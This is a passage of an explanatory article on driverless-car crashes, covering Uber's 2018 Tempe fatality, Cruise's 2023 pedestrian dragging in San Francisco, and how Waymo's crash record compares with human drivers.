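| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. The wrong labels might have mattered less if the system had kept track of her movement.

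Suppose a person is 4 metres from the car's lane and, one second later, 2.6 metres from it. The two positions together give a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, and at that speed the person will reach the lane in just under two seconds. The second position alone would not distinguish the person from a stationary object, such as a parked bicycle.

The system did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber had been worried about false alarms, so the system delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently.

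The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

### What earlier braking could have done

The recorded speeds show that the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 m/s when the system recognised the emergency. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by at most 5 m/s² per second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had left. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s² per second.

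A rough calculation, which ignores any delay in the brakes and assumes that the woman was still in the way, gives these results:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What actually happened | 63 km/h |
| Emergency braking within the original limits | 56 km/h |
| Emergency braking with the faster build-up | 37 km/h |

Cancelling the one-second pause would therefore have made little difference by itself. Combined with the faster build-up, it would have cut the impact energy to a little over a third, and she might have survived. Recognising her two or three seconds earlier would probably have prevented the collision.

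Slowing the car could also have given her time to walk clear. Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of her movement, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. But Uber's system switched off this braking whenever it was driving the car.

### The safeguards that Uber had removed

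By March 2018, almost every protection against a mistake by Uber's software depended on the operator:

| Safeguard | What Uber had done |
|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking | Switched them off during automated driving |
| Uber's own emergency braking | Delayed it by a second and ruled it out if a collision was unavoidable |
| A second person in the car | Removed that person about five months earlier |
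| Checks on the operators | Installed cameras but rarely reviewed the videos |

Uber had reasons for these choices. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the Volvo's brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. The second person had mostly made notes on a laptop, and a new tablet made this simple enough for one operator. But that operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice if she picked up her phone.

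She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. For 34% of the time the car was moving on her last trip, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. The NTSB also noted that people are worse at spotting failures in a system that rarely fails, which fits the experiments on people taking over from automation.

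The car had a driver, both legally and physically, but for the five seconds that mattered it was effectively without one. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. The case therefore supports the claim that a person can prevent an accident or make it less severe, but only if that person is watching.

Uber later kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also changed the software to keep a record of an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a new version of the software began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

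### San Francisco, October 2023

The second crash involved a car with nobody on board. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its remote staff could assist a car but did not watch it continuously. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed the road against the signal and stopped in front of a Nissan, which was in the lane next to a Cruise car. The Nissan hit her, and its driver fled.

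Koopman reconstructed the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, it predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But the system did not account for collisions between other road users, so the car didn't slow down. The Nissan hit her about two seconds later.

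The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that the car would not have hit her if it had braked at that moment. It sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It stopped again almost nine seconds after the impact. She survived with severe injuries.

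Pulling out of traffic is often a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, and would have been reasonable after a minor side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the system failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own location wrong. Together these errors led the car to keep driving instead of making an emergency stop. Exponent found no broken hardware or software fault in the narrow sense. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never identified them.

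The dragging is strong evidence that autonomy can affect severity, because the collision had already happened. The pullover could not make it more or less likely, only add to the harm. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. (The Nissan's driver is a reminder that human drivers don't always behave like this one.)

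Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed their approval before it drove off. Requiring approval would have made the car less autonomous when a person's judgement was most useful. However, a car waiting for approval can block an ambulance or get hit from behind, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Requiring approval only after a possible collision with a person would avoid most of these problems.

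Automation also limited the harm somewhat. The woman's body made a wheel slip, and the system responded by slowing the car to a stop. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) later filed with a California regulator. Cruise showed or tried to show the officials a video of the whole event, but internet problems disrupted several of the showings, and its staff did not point out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

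### Waymo's record against human drivers

If removing the driver generally made accidents worse, the effect might show up in the record of the largest driverless taxi company in the United States. The record points strongly the other way. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance:

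| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the company's published percentages and differences. The ranges are exact Poisson intervals, a standard method for rare events, and treat the human figures as certain. For example, a count of 3 is compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and 8.8 is still 85% below 58.

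These figures include every crash in which a Waymo car made contact while driving, whoever was at fault, and they count injuries to people outside the car. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury count a little. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much.

The result is also fairly consistent over time. A peer-reviewed study of about the first 56 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

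### How fair the comparison is

The comparison with human drivers is less exact than Quartz (2026) implies by describing it as covering identical routes at the same time. The human figures come from police records and estimates of annual mileage in the same counties. Waymo's researchers leave out motorways and give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. They cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

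Another adjustment raises the human figure for injuries, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without it, the expected number would be about 696 (1,024 × 0.68), and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The figure for serious injuries, which is the most important result, has no such adjustment.

The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A comparison with attentive, sober drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent car models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, so newer safety equipment does not explain much of the difference.

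Waymo's own researchers did much of this work. Their main studies have passed peer review, and the company publishes the data so that others can check the calculations. Analysts quoted by Quartz also note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results are weak evidence about driving in snow or on country roads, and no evidence about other companies' cars.

They also provide little evidence about deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. Even if a fleet drove 271 million miles without a death, the 3/n rule would show only that its rate was probably below one per 90 million miles. The rate for all US driving is roughly one death per 80 million miles. Very rare disasters are even harder to rule out.

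### Milder crashes and worse faults

Waymo's crashes seem to be milder as well as fewer. About 1.6% of its injury crashes involved a serious injury or death (3 of 183), compared with 5.7% for human drivers (58 of 1,024). Part of this difference may come from reporting, because Waymo has to report any alleged injury, however slight. Another part comes from the kinds of crash that remain, since nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Those fell by only 48%, while injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%.

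None of this measures how bad a malfunction is. Most of the crashes that Waymo avoids are ones that people cause by speeding, drinking or not paying attention, so the total can fall even if the car's own rare mistakes have worse results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three fleets cover the same distance:

| | Ordinary crashes | Serious | Crashes after a software fault | Serious | All serious crashes |
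|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, no automation | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Automated, with an attentive driver | 190 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Automated, without a driver | 190 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Without a driver, a crash after a software fault is four times as likely to be serious, because nobody is there to brake at the last moment or keep the car stopped afterwards. But the driverless fleet has 88% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and a smaller share of its crashes are serious (3%, compared with 5% for human drivers). The Cruise crash and Waymo's figures could therefore both be typical of driverless cars.

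The middle row is the most difficult to achieve, as Tempe showed.

A total also cannot show what happened in a particular crash. In January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing the road near a school in Santa Monica. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives only preliminary facts, so it would be premature to call the collision a malfunction. Investigators still have to determine whether the car could have slowed sooner.

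### When every car has the same fault

The car in Tempe used the same system as the rest of Uber's Volvo test fleet, so any of those cars could have lost track of a pedestrian in the same way. Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash.

In a more recent example, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars in May 2025 because it could let a car run into a gate, a chain or a similar barrier. The company had counted 16 such collisions, none of which injured anyone. The shared fault increased the number of collisions but not the harm in each. Waymo had already installed corrected software throughout the fleet by the end of 2024, so no car had to go to a garage for the recall.

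On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign for every direction, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. However, so many cars requested confirmation at the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road and added to the congestion.

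Remote workers can be a good backup when one car needs help, but they can fall far behind when hundreds need it at once. If 20 workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute. At five requests a minute, no car has to wait. At 200 a minute, the queue grows by 160 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait 40 minutes for an answer.

### How the software changes

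Driverless cars constantly update their estimates of where people are and where those people are going. These updates change the information going into the networks, not the weights, so they aren't online learning. Uber's system in Tempe updated its estimates badly, but its software had a fixed version number. Uber's engineers used data from the road to develop later versions, and tried the relevant changes in a simulation before testing resumed nine months after the crash.

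Waymo describes a similar process, in which it evaluates each candidate release against set criteria and decides whether to approve it before the cars use it. Waymo does not specifically discuss weights in its account. But a network that kept learning on the road would soon differ from the approved release, so the process makes sense only if the networks stay frozen between updates.

Frequent updates still make the safety record harder to interpret. Waymo's figures mostly combine all its releases, because each release has driven too few miles to be assessed separately. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the 3/n rule a single release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was safer than human drivers.
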